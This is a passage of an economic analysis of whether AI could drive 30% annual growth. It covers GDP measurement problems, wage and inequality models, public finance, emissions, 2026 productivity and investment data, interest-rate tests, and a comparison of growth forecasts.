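Conversely, GDP can grow explosively without an explosion in prosperity. Suppose factory goods grow by 30% a year but take only 10% of spending, while the other 90% goes to live performances that grow by 1%. Real GDP grows by 3.9%. If the government banned live performances, which few governments would do, growth would jump to 30% even though people would be worse off.

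### How much this weakens GDP as a measure

Countries with higher GDP per person are nearly always better places to live, and life has improved as GDP has grown. Trammell accepts this but doesn't think it settles the matter. In the example where more inventions mean slower growth, richer countries would still be better off than poorer ones, and later centuries better off than earlier ones. For AI, the relevant comparison is between possible futures, which we can't make from history because it has followed only one path.

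Another defence is that spending shares reflect how much people value a little more of each good. An extra transistor did much more for people when computers filled rooms than it does now, so transistors should count for less now. Over a single year, while tastes and products change little, real GDP growth is a reasonable measure of how much more people are getting of what they want. This seems right, but it doesn't help much over decades, when small differences in the weights accumulate and most of the products are new.

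It is also unclear why the supply of new goods should always grow slowly. If robots could make everything, including more robots, they could presumably increase the supply of new goods as easily as that of old ones. Measured growth would then stay low only if people kept shifting their spending to whatever was hardest to make more of. If some people kept wanting more of what robots can make, such as spacecraft, they would spend part of their money on it, and growth could be very fast.

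Trammell finds this argument powerful. Some octopuses could multiply 250,000-fold in a year if all their young survived, and Trammell thinks robots could eventually reproduce even faster. (If an economy's output and energy use both grew 250,000-fold a year, within nine months it would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.) Trammell sees about a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, will hold measured growth below ten times its present rate. Counting other reasons that measured growth could be slow after full automation, such as new goods, raises the chance to about one in two.

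These odds are personal guesses, but the reasoning behind them usefully separates whether AI will transform production from whether that change will show up in GDP. Most growth models don't make this distinction because they assume homothetic tastes. Their predictions of 30% growth are therefore more convincing for quantities of existing goods than for GDP.

### Other measures

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they actually pay. Surveys can estimate it for free services, so it is the most direct way to account for users who pay nothing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* draws on surveys of 1,500 to 2,000 Americans, including one from March 2026 and one from July 2026. In a related project, GDP-B, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask people how much money they would accept to give up a product and add the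 benefits to GDP.

Such surveys rely on people's judgement of a hypothetical choice. They also cover households, while much of AI's value may come from its use in companies. The results are difficult to compare with GDP, which values every unit at the price of the last one sold. If people would demand $1,000 to give up water for a day, that doesn't make the water industry larger than the car industry. Perfect surveys would account for new goods, but real GDP would still depend on the route an economy takes.

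Coyle and Poquiz would rather measure how AI changes work and daily life. They suggest surveys of how people spend their time, including at work, and of the tasks in each job. Companies could report how long they take to make a product. For hospitals and schools, they want statistics on outcomes, such as the accuracy of diagnoses, instead of only counts of appointments or lessons. Change could appear in many of these measures before it appears in GDP. But hours, tasks and diagnoses have no common unit, so they can't be combined into a single growth rate.

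| Measure | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | Free services and new products | Relies on hypothetical choices |
| Time use and tasks | Early signs of automation, housework | No single total |
| Energy use | Physical scale, nearness to limits | Falls when machines become more efficient |
| Physical output | Growth of robots, steel and factories | Leaves out most services |
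| Life expectancy | An outcome nearly everyone values | Changes slowly and leaves out most goods |

Energy use and physical output are the best alternatives to GDP for judging how fast an automated economy is expanding. Electricity use is easy to measure, and Coyle and Poquiz regard it as a useful indicator of AI use for now. But neither energy use nor physical output measures welfare well. An economy could double its steel production every year to build weapons, or cure most diseases without using more energy.

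Life expectancy has the opposite problem. It rose by only about 13% in the United States between 1960 and 2019, while real GDP grew about sixfold. However good medicine became, life expectancy could never rise by 30% a year for long, because every extra year of life takes a year to live. Trammell and Charles Jones have worked on a broader measure of how well off people are that combines interest rates with the value people place on reducing their risk of death. Trammell doubts that any one number can replace GDP for every purpose.

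### What a 30% threshold can show

If a good statistical agency that updated its weights every quarter reported that world GDP had grown by 30% in a year, the change would have to be broad or very large. Even a sector that grew tenfold would need about 11% of spending to produce that growth by itself, as the table of the fast sector shows. Such growth would therefore be strong evidence that machines were expanding the supply of things people still spend a lot on. That is one reason GDP remains a sensible basis for bets on explosive growth, such as Moll's.

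At 30% annual growth, GDP would be a less reliable measure of how much people's lives had improved. After ten years, real GDP would be 13.8 times as large, but people would be buying a different mix of goods, and it wouldn't make sense to call them 13.8 times as well off. The figure also wouldn't show whether the extra output consisted of medicine, houses or more machines.

Growth below 30% would be much harder to interpret. Measured growth of 5% could mean that AI had spread slowly and was making ordinary work a little more productive. It could also mean that robots were doubling every year, that most manufactured goods were almost free and that people were spending nearly all their money on land, new inventions and one another's company. Economists could quickly distinguish these two economies using statistics on electricity use, robot production and working hours, even if GDP growth were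 the same in both.

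## What growth ten times faster would change

Ten years of 30% growth would make the world economy 13.8 times as large, but most people's wages could still fall. Who gained would depend mainly on who owned the machines and what governments taxed. Some consequences follow from arithmetic, others hold only in particular models, and the effects on politics are mostly conjecture.

### Wages and the labour share

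Wages rose enormously in the industrial age because labour was scarce. Korinek (2024) explains in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that factories could multiply quickly and people could not. Machines that could do all human work would end this scarcity.

Total wages equal output multiplied by the labour share. In the United States that share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, according to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026). If output rose 13.8-fold, the share could fall to 4.2% before workers as a group earned less than they do now. But whether wages would rise or fall depends on how machines and workers compete, and economists' models differ on this.

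In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computation they require. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises over time. Every task is essential, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Labour stays scarce as long as there is more capital for each automated task than labour for each remaining one. If automation outpaces investment, people compete with machines for the same tasks, and the wage falls to what a machine earns.

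Wages can collapse well before full automation. The model starts with machines doing 61% of tasks and 4.6 units of capital per worker. If capital stayed at that level, wages would reach their lowest point when machines could do 82% of tasks. Investment postpones the collapse, so wages depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation.

| Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
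| All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A large burst, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the second and third scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. Each unit of capital produces half its own value annually, a tenth of the capital wears out each year, and savers choose to invest 56% of output (0.56 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.18). The wage falls from about 1.40 units of output to 0.5, a loss of 64%. Better machines would both speed up growth and soften the fall in wages. For growth to reach 30%, a unit of capital would have to produce 0.74 units a year, and the wage, which equals that number in this model, would then fall by 47%.

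The size of the collapse depends on the choice of equations. Trammell and Korinek point out that other equations fit the same historical data and could give a higher or lower wage after full automation. Korinek and Suh find that wages can keep growing if society reserves enough jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more optimistic about wages, though not about the labour share. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production might be bottleneck work, and hospitality supplementary. AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Nobody will pay a person more than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, so wages level off while output keeps growing, and the labour share falls towards zero. Yet total wages are higher than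 they were before AI.

The proof assumes that some workers could move to a zone without AI and produce exactly what they used to. If they don't move there in a competitive economy, they must be producing at least as much where they are. Restrepo acknowledges that this argument works only if the zone needs nothing that the AI economy could also use.

Workers in Korinek and Suh's simulations do need something of that kind, namely capital. Renting it costs about 16% of its value a year at the start and 50% after full automation. A zone that kept its old methods would then pay 2.3 units of output per worker for its machines and produce only 2.1. The two results are therefore compatible. Workers lose if demand from automated production prices them out of the equipment, land or energy they need, and otherwise gain.

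Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the robots had different strengths from people, human workers as a group would gain by trading with them. But better robots can also draw investment away from the equipment people use. In one of their models, with the usual capital exponent of 0.3, robots that improved by 30% a year would lower wages unless the technology people work with improved by at least 13% a year.

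Nobody knows how high Restrepo's cap on wages would be in dollars. An H100 chip that cost $35,000 and ran continuously for five years would cost 80 cents an hour, excluding electricity. Restrepo cites estimates that the brain performs as much computation as 10 to 1,000 such chips, which would put the cap between $8 and $800 an hour. This range is based on recent chip prices, and the cap would change with the value of computing.

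Wages also depend on how the economy reaches full automation. Restrepo shows that if computing power is the scarce input, total wages rise steadily on the way. If computing is plentiful and progress depends on new algorithms, a worker's pay can drop overnight when AI can do the last task that required that worker's skills. By the estimates Restrepo cites, all the world's computers together could match at most about 100,000 human brains. Trammell and Korinek, who use a lower estimate of the brain's computation, calculate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if software were as efficient as the brain. Both numbers are far below the 3.6 billion human workers, so computing would probably be scarce at first, which makes a steady rise in wages more likely, at least for the average worker.

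### Who owns the machines

As the labour share falls, a growing part of income goes to the owners of capital, and ownership is far more concentrated than wages. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* illustrates this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About 42% of Americans own no shares.

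If all income came from capital and every kind of capital did equally well, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But Trammell and Patel expect shares to do better than ordinary houses, which are most of what many poorer families own and are of no use for making robots. That would push inequality even higher.

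They also expect inequality to keep growing afterwards. Today, when rich people save more, the additional capital earns a lower return and makes workers more productive, which raises wages. Both effects limit inequality, and full automation would remove them. If two equally rich families earn 30% a year on their wealth, and one reinvests all its earnings while the other spends half, the first will be almost 12 times as rich as the second after 20 years.

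Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that their argument involves many separate issues, including how fast equipment wears out and who ultimately bears a tax. The initial jump in inequality seems much more certain than the endless divergence, because the jump requires only today's pattern of ownership and a falling labour share. The divergence also requires that some families save more than others for generations and that governments let them keep the proceeds.

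However, redistribution would be cheap relative to output. After ten years of 30% growth, 5% of output would equal 69% of today's output, more than all of today's wages.

### Taxes, debt and pensions

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) prove that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the maximum revenue from a labour tax approaches zero as a share of output.

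Government revenue could still grow in absolute terms. ITIF (2026), an American think tank, calculates that the US labour share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year to reduce federal revenue, and that ordinary growth would make up the loss a year later. With 30% growth, the share would have to fall below 44% in the first year to reduce revenue, even if the government taxed only wages. This is a good reason to doubt that governments would immediately run out of money, but a weaker one if millions of people lose their jobs and need support, or if people expect public services to improve along with everything else.

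Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxes to consumption. A constant consumption tax falls on spending from old wealth as well as from wages, and doesn't discourage investment. But it would raise too little if AI systems used most of the economy's output for their own purposes. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, since whatever people take now can no longer grow. In their simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or around 4% of the capital each year. In an economy that invested half its output and grew 30% a year, capital would be worth 17 months of output, so this tax would raise nearly 6% of output.

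Taxing robots or computing power too early would discourage companies from building them, so Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments prepare by buying shares in AI companies through sovereign wealth funds.

Growth of 30% a year would quickly shrink existing public debt relative to output. A debt equal to one year's output would fall to 7% of output after ten years if its real value stayed constant. But new borrowing could be ruinous. In Korinek and Suh's automated economy, capital earns 40% a year after depreciation, while output grows by 18%. If bond buyers demanded the same return, debt that the government kept refinancing would grow much faster than the economy.

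If the number of pensioners and the real value of each pension stayed the same, pensions that cost 10% of output today would cost 0.7% after ten years of 30% growth. But a pension linked to average wages might fall, and a scheme financed by payroll contributions could run out of money during a boom. The country could easily afford to rescue the scheme, but it would have to tax something other than wages.

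### Countries that start late

If one economy grew by 30% a year and another by 3%, the first would grow about tenfold relative to the second in ten years, so even a short head start would matter.

| Head start | Leader's output relative to the follower's, if they began equal |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.26 times |
| 2 years | 1.6 times |
| 5 years | 3.2 times |
| 10 years | 10.3 times |

The gap would stop widening once the follower also grew by 30% a year, but it wouldn't close. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and methods made their underused labour much more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would remove this advantage and make a country's income depend on how much capital it started with. Some countries with valuable natural resources could still catch up, and the Gulf states are already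 attracting data centres.

This argument explains why gaps might persist better than it explains why they would become enormous. Machines that can build more machines are useful anywhere, so a country that could buy a few might soon grow at 30% too. A five-year delay would put it 3.2 times further behind, which is less than the gap between the United States and the average country in 2001. The outcome would be very different if the leaders refused to sell the machines. If a country with a quarter of world output grew at 30% for ten years while the rest grew at 3%, it would produce 77% of world output, though how it would use that position is conjecture.

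Sharing the gains would also be harder between countries than within them, because a poor country can't tax machines in other countries. In *Transformative AI*, a speech at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) called the distribution problem most severe at the global level.

### Emissions and resources

If output grew by 30% a year, emissions per unit of output would have to fall by 23% a year to keep total emissions constant. If emissions per unit fell by only 2% a year, roughly the best recent rate of improvement in energy efficiency, yearly emissions would rise elevenfold in ten years. Over that decade, the world would emit as much carbon dioxide as it would in almost 50 years at today's rate.

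No one seems to have tested growth that fast in a climate model. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate. In their fastest scenario, which they call explosive and compare to an industrial revolution, output per person grows by 4.1% a year in 2100, versus 1.8% without AI. The AI in their model uses energy but also makes the economy less carbon-intensive and helps people adapt to warming.

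| Scenario, with weak climate policy | Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes of CO₂ | Additional warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.8 | none |
| AI comparable to earlier information technology | 76.2 | 0.1°C |
| AI comparable to an industrial revolution | 111.1 | 0.8°C (4.2°C in total) |

In the fastest scenario, climate costs cancel about a quarter of AI's economic gains, but only 1.1% with the best possible carbon tax. Limiting warming to 2°C raises the optimal rate of investment in AI by 2100 from 5.1% of output to 12.7%, because a damaged economy benefits less from AI. In this model, climate policy therefore matters more than whether AI makes the economy grow faster. This is less clear at 30% growth, where clean energy would have to grow as fast as everything else.

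Data centres and AI cause roughly 0.5% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions today, and a modest boost to economic growth could add far more warming than AI's own emissions do, according to Walsh in *Can AI’s climate benefits outweigh its costs?* *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures* (2026) estimates that AI could raise total emissions up to 2040 by as much as 11% or cut them by as much as 1.4%, depending on policy and on how fast AI grows.

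O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that explosive growth could be catastrophic for the environment. Growing an economy without using more energy and materials has proved very hard, and a factory that becomes more efficient usually produces more instead of just saving resources. They propose caps on resource use. The historical pattern is real, but it comes from economies that grew by a few per cent a year and rarely put a high price on pollution.

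Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, suppose that AI raises the growth of electricity use from 3% to 15% a year. They conclude that this would exhaust all the Earth's energy sources in decades rather than millennia. (Smith works for the space company Blue Origin.) That contrast looks exaggerated. By their own rule, the time left is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so growth five times as fast would only cut it to a fifth. If energy use grew by 15% a year, it would match all the sunlight reaching the Earth in 65 years, compared with about 300 years at 3%.

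### Laws and elections

An economy growing at 30% a year would expand 2.9-fold between elections held four years apart, about as much as it would in 35 years at 3%. If a law took two years to pass, the economy would be 69% larger when it came into force than when it was drafted.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that institutions could not keep up with a century of technological change in a decade. If the twentieth century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks." MacAskill and Moorhouse also compare the problem to technology advancing at its usual speed while everyone is awake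 for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human thought and the schedules of institutions to keep limiting how fast decisions can be made, though they agree that AI advisers might help a great deal. Some decisions, such as how to share power over AI itself, would also come before the best advisers existed.

Both sides seem partly right. AI could draft a bill or estimate its costs in minutes. Legislators could shorten official notice periods, and might do so quickly in an emergency. But voters would still need time to see whether a policy had worked, and AI can't shorten that time without taking some of the decision away from them.

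The severity of the strain would also depend on what drove the growth. If the economy grew by 30% a year mainly by copying existing robots and factories, governments would face disputes over land, jobs and taxes, but few unfamiliar technologies. If automated research drove the growth, governments might have to regulate new weapons and medicines every few months on top of these disputes, which makes the missile crisis a better comparison for this case.

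## Whether today's data show an acceleration coming

If an economic singularity were approaching, some statistics should start to change well before growth reached 30%. In 2026, American companies are spending extraordinary amounts on AI, and workers' share of income is at a record low. But output and productivity are growing at rates that were ordinary in the twentieth century, and judging by long-term interest rates, few investors are confident of explosive growth.

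### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus reasoned that rapidly improving computers can transform an economy only if people and firms shift their spending towards them. If only consumers did so, overall growth could rise no higher than the growth rate of information goods, but if firms could also replace workers with information capital, growth could rise without limit. Nordhaus therefore ran one test on what Americans buy and six on how American firms produce, using data up to about 2015.

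| Statistic | What it should do before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods that get cheaper | Rise as a share of consumption | Fell slightly |
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Be above one | Unclear |
| Productivity growth | Rise | Fell |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Rose slowly |
| Capital relative to output | Rise faster and faster | Fell slightly |
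| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100% | Rose slowly |
| Productivity outside information technology | Speed up, if official figures understate how much computers improve | No general change |

The consumption test covered 89 kinds of spending since 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information goods as a group gained share, but the effect on growth was tiny. Computers rose from about 2.0% to 2.6% of consumption in a decade while their relative price fell by 10% a year, and this added only 0.06 points to annual growth.

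Nordhaus's estimates of the elasticity for 1948–2014 ranged from 0.66 to 1.12, depending mainly on whether he assumed that technology had steadily favoured one input over the other. The estimates that Jones and Tonetti cite are all below one, so this test still gives no clear support for a singularity.

Nordhaus extrapolated the two statistics that had moved in the direction expected before a singularity. Capital's share of income had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80% in about 2100, give or take 20 years. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches that level. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

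The extrapolation is the weakest part of this argument because it assumes that trends will continue, whereas a singularity would break them. The tests are better evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2015 than that none would begin before 2100. Nordhaus published the final version of the paper in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

### The same statistics in 2026

Productivity growth has recovered, but only to about its long-run average. Output per hour in American non-farm businesses rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and an average of 2.2% since 1947.

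Growth was much faster in the latest quarter. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 4.9%, the highest since 2020, and real GDP at 4.3%, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). But quarterly growth varies a lot. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts annualised growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second and 0.2% in the fourth. Business output grew by 2.6% over the latest year.

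Capital's share of income has continued to rise. Workers received 52.7% of output in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.3% for capital. Over the past year, productivity grew by 2.4% but real hourly pay by only 0.7%. But at the rates of increase Nordhaus measured after 2000, capital's share would still take another 70 to 78 years to reach 80%, until about 2100.

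The largest change is in investment. The table shows the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026).

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, billions of dollars | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| As a share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
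| As a share of US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 4.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

(These shares are somewhat too high, because the spending is worldwide and includes things like Amazon's warehouses.)

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. Official figures also show today's boom. According to first estimates, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, software 9.6% and research 7.5% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, Associated Press).

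This spending has not yet changed the capital stock much. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, as Wachter and Wachter assume, the five companies' capital will be worth about $1.4 trillion at the end of 2026, up from $620 billion in 2022. That $1.4 trillion is about 2% of America's private capital. The economy's total capital has been growing more slowly than in 2013–2019, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. So capital is probably not growing faster than output.

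But spending can't keep growing this fast for long without faster economic growth. If it continued to rise by 44% a year, the rate Wachter and Wachter estimate for 2027, it would equal all American private investment by about 2032.

Consumer and business spending on AI services has also passed Nordhaus's demand test so far. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that spending on running AI models more than doubled in 2025, even though prices fell steeply. But new products often pass this test at first. The share of consumption spent on internet access grew by about 25% a year between 1990 and 2012, without any lasting acceleration in economic growth.

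### Whether AI explains the rise in productivity

Productivity growth has risen from 1.3% a year in 2013–2019 to 2.4% since 2022. CSIS attributes the rise to a delayed adjustment in the labour market. In 2020 and 2021, many companies kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover sooner than it did. Since then, they have produced more without adding many hours of work, which raises output per hour even if technology stays the same.

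Three pieces of evidence support this explanation:

1. Output has grown at about its earlier pace, while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the internet boom of 1995–2000, output growth itself rose from its usual 3% or so to 5%.
2. Industries that had kept the most surplus workers later reduced their hours growth the most. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted this, and none predicted faster productivity growth up to 2024.
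3. A measure of total factor productivity from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which allows for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, rose by just 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

This account is convincing for the years up to 2024 but less complete for 2026. Companies can shed surplus workers only once, and productivity was still growing by 2.4% a year almost five years after they started. In the latest quarter, hours were unchanged and output grew at a 4.9% rate, which looks more like the 1990s, though one quarter is very little evidence. The industry data also end before most companies had access to AI agents.

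Other economists give AI a small role. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI has had a small effect on national productivity and that most of the recent improvement has causes older than generative AI. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, told Yicai (*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026) that AI may have added a total of half a percentage point to productivity since 2019, or less than 0.1 points a year. He estimates that perhaps a tenth of companies have learned to use AI well, while others have hired people to experiment with it and are less productive for now.

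The strongest evidence for an AI effect comes from the information sector, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. Output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). Growth in the sector's output per worker has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010. The bank's figures imply that the sector, which employs 1.8% of workers, produces about 7% of real output, so the six percentage points of growth above the average would add roughly 0.4 points to national productivity growth.

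That is a substantial contribution, but much of it may come from producing AI rather than using it. Nordhaus's final test was meant to separate the two. Between 1987 and 2014, total factor productivity in the computer industry grew by 7.6% a year, but productivity growth in most other industries did not speed up. An acceleration in trucking, hospitals or construction would be much better evidence that AI was changing the whole economy. There is no sign of one in manufacturing, where output per hour fell by 0.1% over the latest year.

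### What interest rates imply

Official statistics describe the past, while interest rates depend on what people expect. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using them to test whether investors believe in transformative AI. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a decade has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If many people thought this way, lenders would be scarce and borrowers plentiful, so real interest rates would rise. The standard formula is

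r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the growth of consumption per person, and ρ measures impatience. θ measures how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If θ is 2, growth of 30% gives an interest rate of 61%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish point out that interest rates should also rise if people expect AI to kill everyone, because there would be no future to save for. Interest rates were low when they wrote, so they concluded that investors expected neither outcome within about 30 years.

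In May 2026, American government bonds that protect against inflation paid 2.7% a year over 30 years, according to Wachter and Wachter. That is far below 31%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a 30-year rate also covers the years before a boom and depends on how likely investors think it is. Suppose that consumption per person grows by 2% a year for 20 years, and that there is then some chance of ten years at 30%. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, the formula gives these rates for a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years:

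| Chance of the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.0% |
| 90% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 11.1% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth barely changes the bond's interest rate. The bond pays the same amount whether or not the boom happens, but people would be 11 times richer after a boom and would value the money much less, so the bond's price depends mostly on the future without one. A rate of 2.7% is good evidence that investors as a group don't think explosive growth is likely in the next 30 years, but we can't use it to tell a 10% chance from none, because nobody knows the normal rate to within 0.3 points.

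Investors could also expect rapid growth without pushing up rates this much, because uncertainty makes people save as a precaution. In Wachter and Wachter's model, long-run growth is expected to average about 7% a year, yet the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point, while the extra return investors demand for holding stocks rises by three points. People who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, especially if they own few stocks and doubt that anyone will share the gains with them.

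Investors could also be wrong. Those who foresee a boom can bet on higher rates, but they may have to wait decades to be proved right, and by the time they collected their winnings they would already be rich. They may also have too little money to move a market as large as government debt. Rates also move for many other reasons. The 30-year real rate was below zero in 2021, and heavier government borrowing and tighter monetary policy could explain much of its rise since then.

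### What AI investment implies

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI must have become for the spending of the five large technology companies to make sense. In their model, the best amount of AI capital is proportional to the productivity of the AI sector. If productivity rises by a factor B, the companies need B times as much capital, and must also replace the quarter that wears out each year. Starting from capital of K, total investment over four years is

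B × K × (1 + 3 × 0.25) − 0.75 × K

With K at $620 billion and investment at $2,452 billion for 2024–2027, B is 2.7. The result doesn't depend much on the estimate for 2027. If spending that year only matched its 2026 level, B would be 2.4, and if it fell to its 2025 level, B would be 2.0.

A 2.7-fold improvement in the AI sector would add about 5 percentage points to GDP in total by 2030. Wachter and Wachter suppose a 50% chance of another improvement of the same size in 2029, and the same chance again in 2030. In what they call the singularity scenario, both occur. These two would add 58 points in total, and AI would produce 39% of output, up from about 3% before the boom.

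Only the 5-point figure comes from the investment data. The 50% chances are an assumption, chosen to represent maximum uncertainty, so the 58-point figure is not evidence of what companies expect. For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter infer a 4% annual chance of another boom from share prices. American shares pay dividends of only about 1% of their price, which would be reasonable if investors required a real return of 8% and expected dividends to grow by 7% a year. But companies also return cash by buying back shares, and counting that cash would lower the growth rate investors seem to expect.

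The spending could also be a mistake. Companies laid far more fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s than customers needed. Wachter and Wachter note that competing companies may each build as if they will win most of the market, and so build too much in total. Their calculation is therefore fairly good evidence that managers expect AI to become much more valuable, but weak evidence for 30% growth, because a 5-point gain is enough to justify everything the companies have spent.

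### How much warning there would be

Nordhaus expected plenty of warning before a singularity, and his equations show why. With an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows only a fifth as fast as effective capital per worker (the quantity of capital times its productivity). For capital's share to rise from today's 47% to 80%, effective capital per worker would have to grow about 1,750-fold. That would take over 50 years at 15% a year, or 11 years if it doubled annually. At the faster pace, capital's share would rise by about three percentage points a year, which would be easy to notice. If machines could replace workers more easily than Nordhaus assumed, the shift could be much faster.

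GDP data would provide less warning of an acceleration. American statisticians publish a first estimate about a month after each quarter and then revise it, sometimes by a lot. They first put growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4% and productivity growth at 3.6%, then raised these to 4.3% and 4.9%. Even the full-year estimate of productivity growth changed, from 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) to 2.4%. Figures for individual industries and for the world take longer.

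Because quarterly growth is erratic, economists would probably want about a year of unusual figures before they agreed that the trend had changed. Growth of 6% would be unusual enough, although the recovery from the pandemic produced about that much in 2021. The table shows how long growth would then take to reach 30%.

| Growth rate doubles every | Time from 6% to 30% growth | Warning left after a year's delay |
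|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 11.6 years | 10.6 years |
| 2 years | 4.6 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 year | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 months | 1.2 years | 2 months |

World growth would lag behind growth in the leading country, so American statistics would provide a longer warning before world growth reached the 30% benchmark than the table suggests. The warning would be shorter if GDP missed much of what AI produced.

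Investment is a better early indicator, because companies have to order chips, power stations and robots before they can use them. An economy with today's mix of capital could not grow by 30% a year without investing most of its output, and that investment would be visible years beforehand. Even if machines became cheap enough to make this unnecessary, someone would first have to build the factories that made them. Better software running on existing chips would give the least warning. Faster AI research might show up first in AI companies' own records, which are mostly secret, and the investment figures might not change until the new systems were already in use.

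## What economists and AI developers forecast

Most economists who have estimated AI's effect expect it to add less than three percentage points a year to growth over the next decade. Several people at AI companies expect total annual growth of 10% or more. The two groups disagree about how much work AI will do and how soon companies will use it, but some of the best-known forecasts hardly conflict because they refer to different years or measure different things.

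### The forecasts on one scale

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 estimates from 2023 to 2025. In twelve of them, AI adds at most 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The other two are Korinek and Suh's 18% and *GATE*'s 30%.

Moll and Imas quote three high forecasts from the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30% "and beyond" in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

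This table converts the forecasts to growth in GDP. It assumes that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI and that each point of productivity growth adds a point to GDP growth. (This slightly understates the lowest forecasts, because higher productivity also attracts investment.)

| Forecaster and date | Place and period | Measure and forecast | GDP growth per year | Output after ten years at that rate |
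|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | US, ten years | TFP up by at most 0.7% in total | 2.1% | 1.2 times |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, September 2025 | US, to 2035 | GDP up by 1.5% in total | 2.2% | 1.2 times |
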